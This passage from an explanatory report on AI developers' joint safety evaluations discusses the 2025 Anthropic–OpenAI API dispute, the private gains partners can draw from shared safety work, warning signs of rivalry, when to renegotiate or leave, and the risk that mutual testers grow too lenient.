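Anthropic and OpenAI had a much quicker quarrel in the summer of 2025. According to *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025), it became public on 1 August that Anthropic had revoked OpenAI's access to the Claude API, which lets outside software use the model. Anthropic said that OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, before OpenAI launched GPT-5, and called this "a direct violation of our terms of service".

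Anthropic's terms of service forbid customers to use Claude to build a competing product, train a competing model or reverse engineer the service, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*, which quoted Wired. The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* reported that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and systematically compared it with its own models. The comparisons covered coding, creative writing and safety topics such as self-harm and defamation.

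OpenAI called its actions "industry standard", according to The American Bazaar. Briefly's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access to Claude* reported that OpenAI respected Anthropic's decision but found it disappointing because Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API.

The two statements are partly about different things. Using Claude Code to help write GPT-5's software would be hard to defend as a safety test, whereas comparing the models' answers is common practice. Neither company published records showing how much of each OpenAI did. Some uses fit both descriptions. If OpenAI compares how Claude and an unfinished GPT-5 respond to a suicidal user and then uses the results to improve GPT-5, it has run a safety test and helped build a competing product.

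Anthropic said it would continue to give OpenAI access "for the purposes of benchmarking and safety evaluations", but it didn't explain how the ban would affect that work. Anthropic's staff would have to distinguish permitted use from forbidden use, even though the same prompts could serve both. Developers could avoid some of this problem by putting safety access in a separate contract, with its own accounts and a named list of users. Anthropic could then have cut off OpenAI's product engineers without raising doubts about whether OpenAI's safety testers still had access.

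The dispute didn't stop the two companies from publishing their joint evaluation later that month. Wojciech Zaremba, one of OpenAI's founders, told TechCrunch that the ban had nothing to do with the evaluation. He expected competition to stay fierce even as safety teams tried to work together. Nicholas Carlini, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said he would like OpenAI's safety researchers to keep their access to Claude.

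These events support Zaremba's view, but not very strongly, because the companies had already finished their tests when the ban came. A ban during the tests would have tested his view better. Outsiders also can't tell whether the quarrel is one reason the companies don't seem to have published a second joint evaluation.

No frontier developer seems to have publicly broken off a joint safety project in 2026. That isn't very reassuring, because few such projects were known and partners can let one lapse without announcing it. That year's public disagreements, such as Zuckerberg's opposition to common safety standards, were mostly about whether to cooperate at all.

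### What a partner can gain from safety work

Safety work can give developers private benefits to race for, beyond preventing accidents. A partner can gain better products, marketing material and a list of people to hire.

The largest gains are in products. An agent that stays within its instructions is safer, and customers will also pay more for it. But some of what partners share improves products more than the rest. A new elicitation technique works on later models too, so a partner needs to learn it only once. A list of weaknesses goes out of date as soon as both companies release new models, which gives them a reason to exchange findings again. Exchanging findings should therefore make for a steadier partnership than teaching each other methods, and a developer that wants a long partnership should share its methods slowly, if at all.

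The marketing benefit is less certain. Even if the contract keeps findings out of advertisements, one partner's salesperson can still suggest that a bank ask the other partner about its agents. But if the bank then loses confidence in every company's agents, the hint also hurts the salesperson's own company, which gives that company some reason to keep quiet.

Hiring is an easily overlooked source of rivalry. After a month of joint testing, each company knows which of the other's researchers are best. If one company hires the person who designed a test, it gets the method, and the other loses the only employee who fully understood it.

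A promise not to hire each other's staff can be illegal. In 2010 Google, Apple, Intel and three other companies settled a Justice Department case over agreements not to approach one another's employees. A narrow restriction that a joint project needs may be lawful, but developers should ask a competition lawyer before writing one. It is safer to protect against departures by making sure several people understand each test and treating them well enough that they stay.

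Nobody has measured these private benefits for AI safety. They are probably small when developers share weaknesses they found in models already on sale, and large when a partner learns how to train a better model or elicit better performance from one. A developer can check roughly by asking its own product staff what they would do with the partner's reports. If they are eager to read them, the partner's product staff are probably just as eager to read the developer's.

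### Warning signs

Partners rarely say that their cooperation is turning into rivalry. Most of the signs also have innocent explanations, so a developer should look for a way to tell rivalry from an innocent cause before it accuses anyone.

| Sign | What else could explain it | How to tell | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower replies | A launch, an incident or a cautious lawyer | See whether replies speed up again afterwards | Renegotiate the deadlines, then narrow the work if the partner misses those too |
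| Less candid findings | A safer model, or testers with too little skill or access | Let the partner test an old model with known weaknesses | Bring in a go-between to compare its reports with its test records; leave if it hid something serious |
| Junior staff sent | Routine work, or the departure of a senior researcher | Ask whether the new people can make decisions | Renegotiate who must attend, or narrow the project to routine tests |
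| Disputes over credit | Vague drafting, or researchers worried about their careers | Check dated records of who found what | Bring in a go-between, then clarify the terms |
| Selective publication | Unrepaired weaknesses, or findings too dangerous to print | Count what each company left out, and ask again after the repairs | Renegotiate a full list of results; leave if the partner keeps hiding its own failures |

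The developer needs a record of how its partner behaved when the cooperation was going well. If the partner used to reply within two days and now takes nine, the slowdown is more informative than the nine-day wait alone. It also helps to know whether the partner has slowed down with everyone. If its outside evaluators are waiting longer too, the partner is probably just busy.

The most ambiguous sign of rivalry is a partner sending junior staff in place of senior researchers. The senior researchers may have stopped coming because they have learned what they wanted, as in the learning race, or because they trust the arrangement enough to leave it to others. The change may even help, since a junior engineer who can stop a dangerous test without asking anyone may be a better partner than a famous scientist who has to consult managers first.

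Selective publication is easier to see. Suppose a joint evaluation finds 12 weaknesses in each company's model, and one company's report describes ten of its partner's and two of its own. The company may have a good reason for leaving out the other ten, since they could be harder to repair. But if it still hasn't published them three months after repairing them, that reason no longer applies.

One sign alone should rarely change a developer's mind. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a partnership is going bad, and that replies slow down in 60% of partnerships that are going bad and 40% of healthy ones. After a month of slow replies, its estimate should rise only to 27%. Then the partner fails to report a weakness that the developer already knew about. If this happens in 50% of partnerships that are going bad and 10% of healthy ones, the estimate should rise to 65%. Two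 signs add much less when they share an innocent cause, such as a product launch that both delays replies and keeps senior staff away.

Partners' views of whether a deal is fair can change even if nobody has cheated. In *Learning from Failure*, Ariño and de la Torre (1998) traced the history of a failed international joint venture event by event. They examined how outside shocks affected each partner's view of whether the deal was efficient and fair, and how those views and the quality of the relationship affected each other. For AI developers, such a shock could be a new model that puts one partner far ahead or an incident that brings in regulators. Partners should agree in advance to review their terms within a few weeks of any such event, before either side starts to hold back.

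### Renegotiating, narrowing or leaving

Renegotiation makes sense when both companies still want the work but the terms no longer suit one of them. In the learning race example, B could keep A for the last two quarters by taking over some of A's work. If B did enough to cut A's quarterly cost from 5 to 3, A would gain 1 a quarter. But B's cost would rise from 5 to 7, turning its gain of 1 into a loss of 1. B should agree only if it thinks the methods it has yet to learn will be worth more later, or if it can find a cheaper way to do A's share.

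Narrowing the project is better when one part of it causes most of the trouble. If a partner handles jailbreak reports well but keeps asking how a model was trained, the developer can stop discussing training and continue with the reports. A go-between helps when the partners disagree about facts, such as whether a report left something out, but can't do much about a partner that has lost interest.

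A developer should leave a partnership when its partner has deliberately hidden a serious weakness or misused a finding, or when the work isn't worth the resources it takes and neither side can fix that. Managers often put off the decision because they have already invested so much. Ernst argues that most alliances are too stable. A useful test is whether the developer would start the same project with the same partner today.

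*Termination outcomes in research alliances* (Zollo, 2005) found that research alliances ended more favourably for companies that had experience with the same partner, especially where the partners owned nothing jointly. Experience with alliances in general didn't help, and complex alliances ended worse. This is a reason to keep a first project simple, because the partners will have little shared experience to fall back on if it goes wrong.

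Developers that stop working together should still be able to warn each other about emergencies. They can keep a named contact and phone number on each side after they stop sharing everything else. This takes almost no effort, and an engineer who discovers that a former partner's agent is inside a hospital's network will know whom to call.

### When partners grow too lenient

Partners can also be too lenient with each other. A developer that tests a rival's model in March has a reason to go easy on it if the rival is expected to test the developer's model in April. If both are lenient, their reports will contain little criticism and be nearly useless, and customers who trust those reports will be worse off than if the two had never cooperated.

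Economists also worry that joint ventures weaken price competition. Kogut noted in Chief Executive that joint ventures between large companies can stabilise competition and raise profits across an industry. Stephen Martin argued in 1995 that companies in a research joint venture have an extra reason not to undercut each other, because a price war could also end the venture. Two developers might compete less hard for each other's customers for the same reason, without ever discussing it.

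Leniency is harder to notice than rivalry because nobody inside the partnership complains. One sign is that the partners report fewer serious weaknesses in each other's models while outside evaluators find as many as before. Another is that each company routinely accepts the other's excuses for late fixes.

Accountants have long had this problem with their clients. American law requires the partner who leads a public company's audit to hand over the role after five years. AI developers could replace some of their testers every year, although they would lose some of the trust those testers had built. They could also have a third-party evaluator repeat one test in ten, chosen at random after the partners have submitted their reports.
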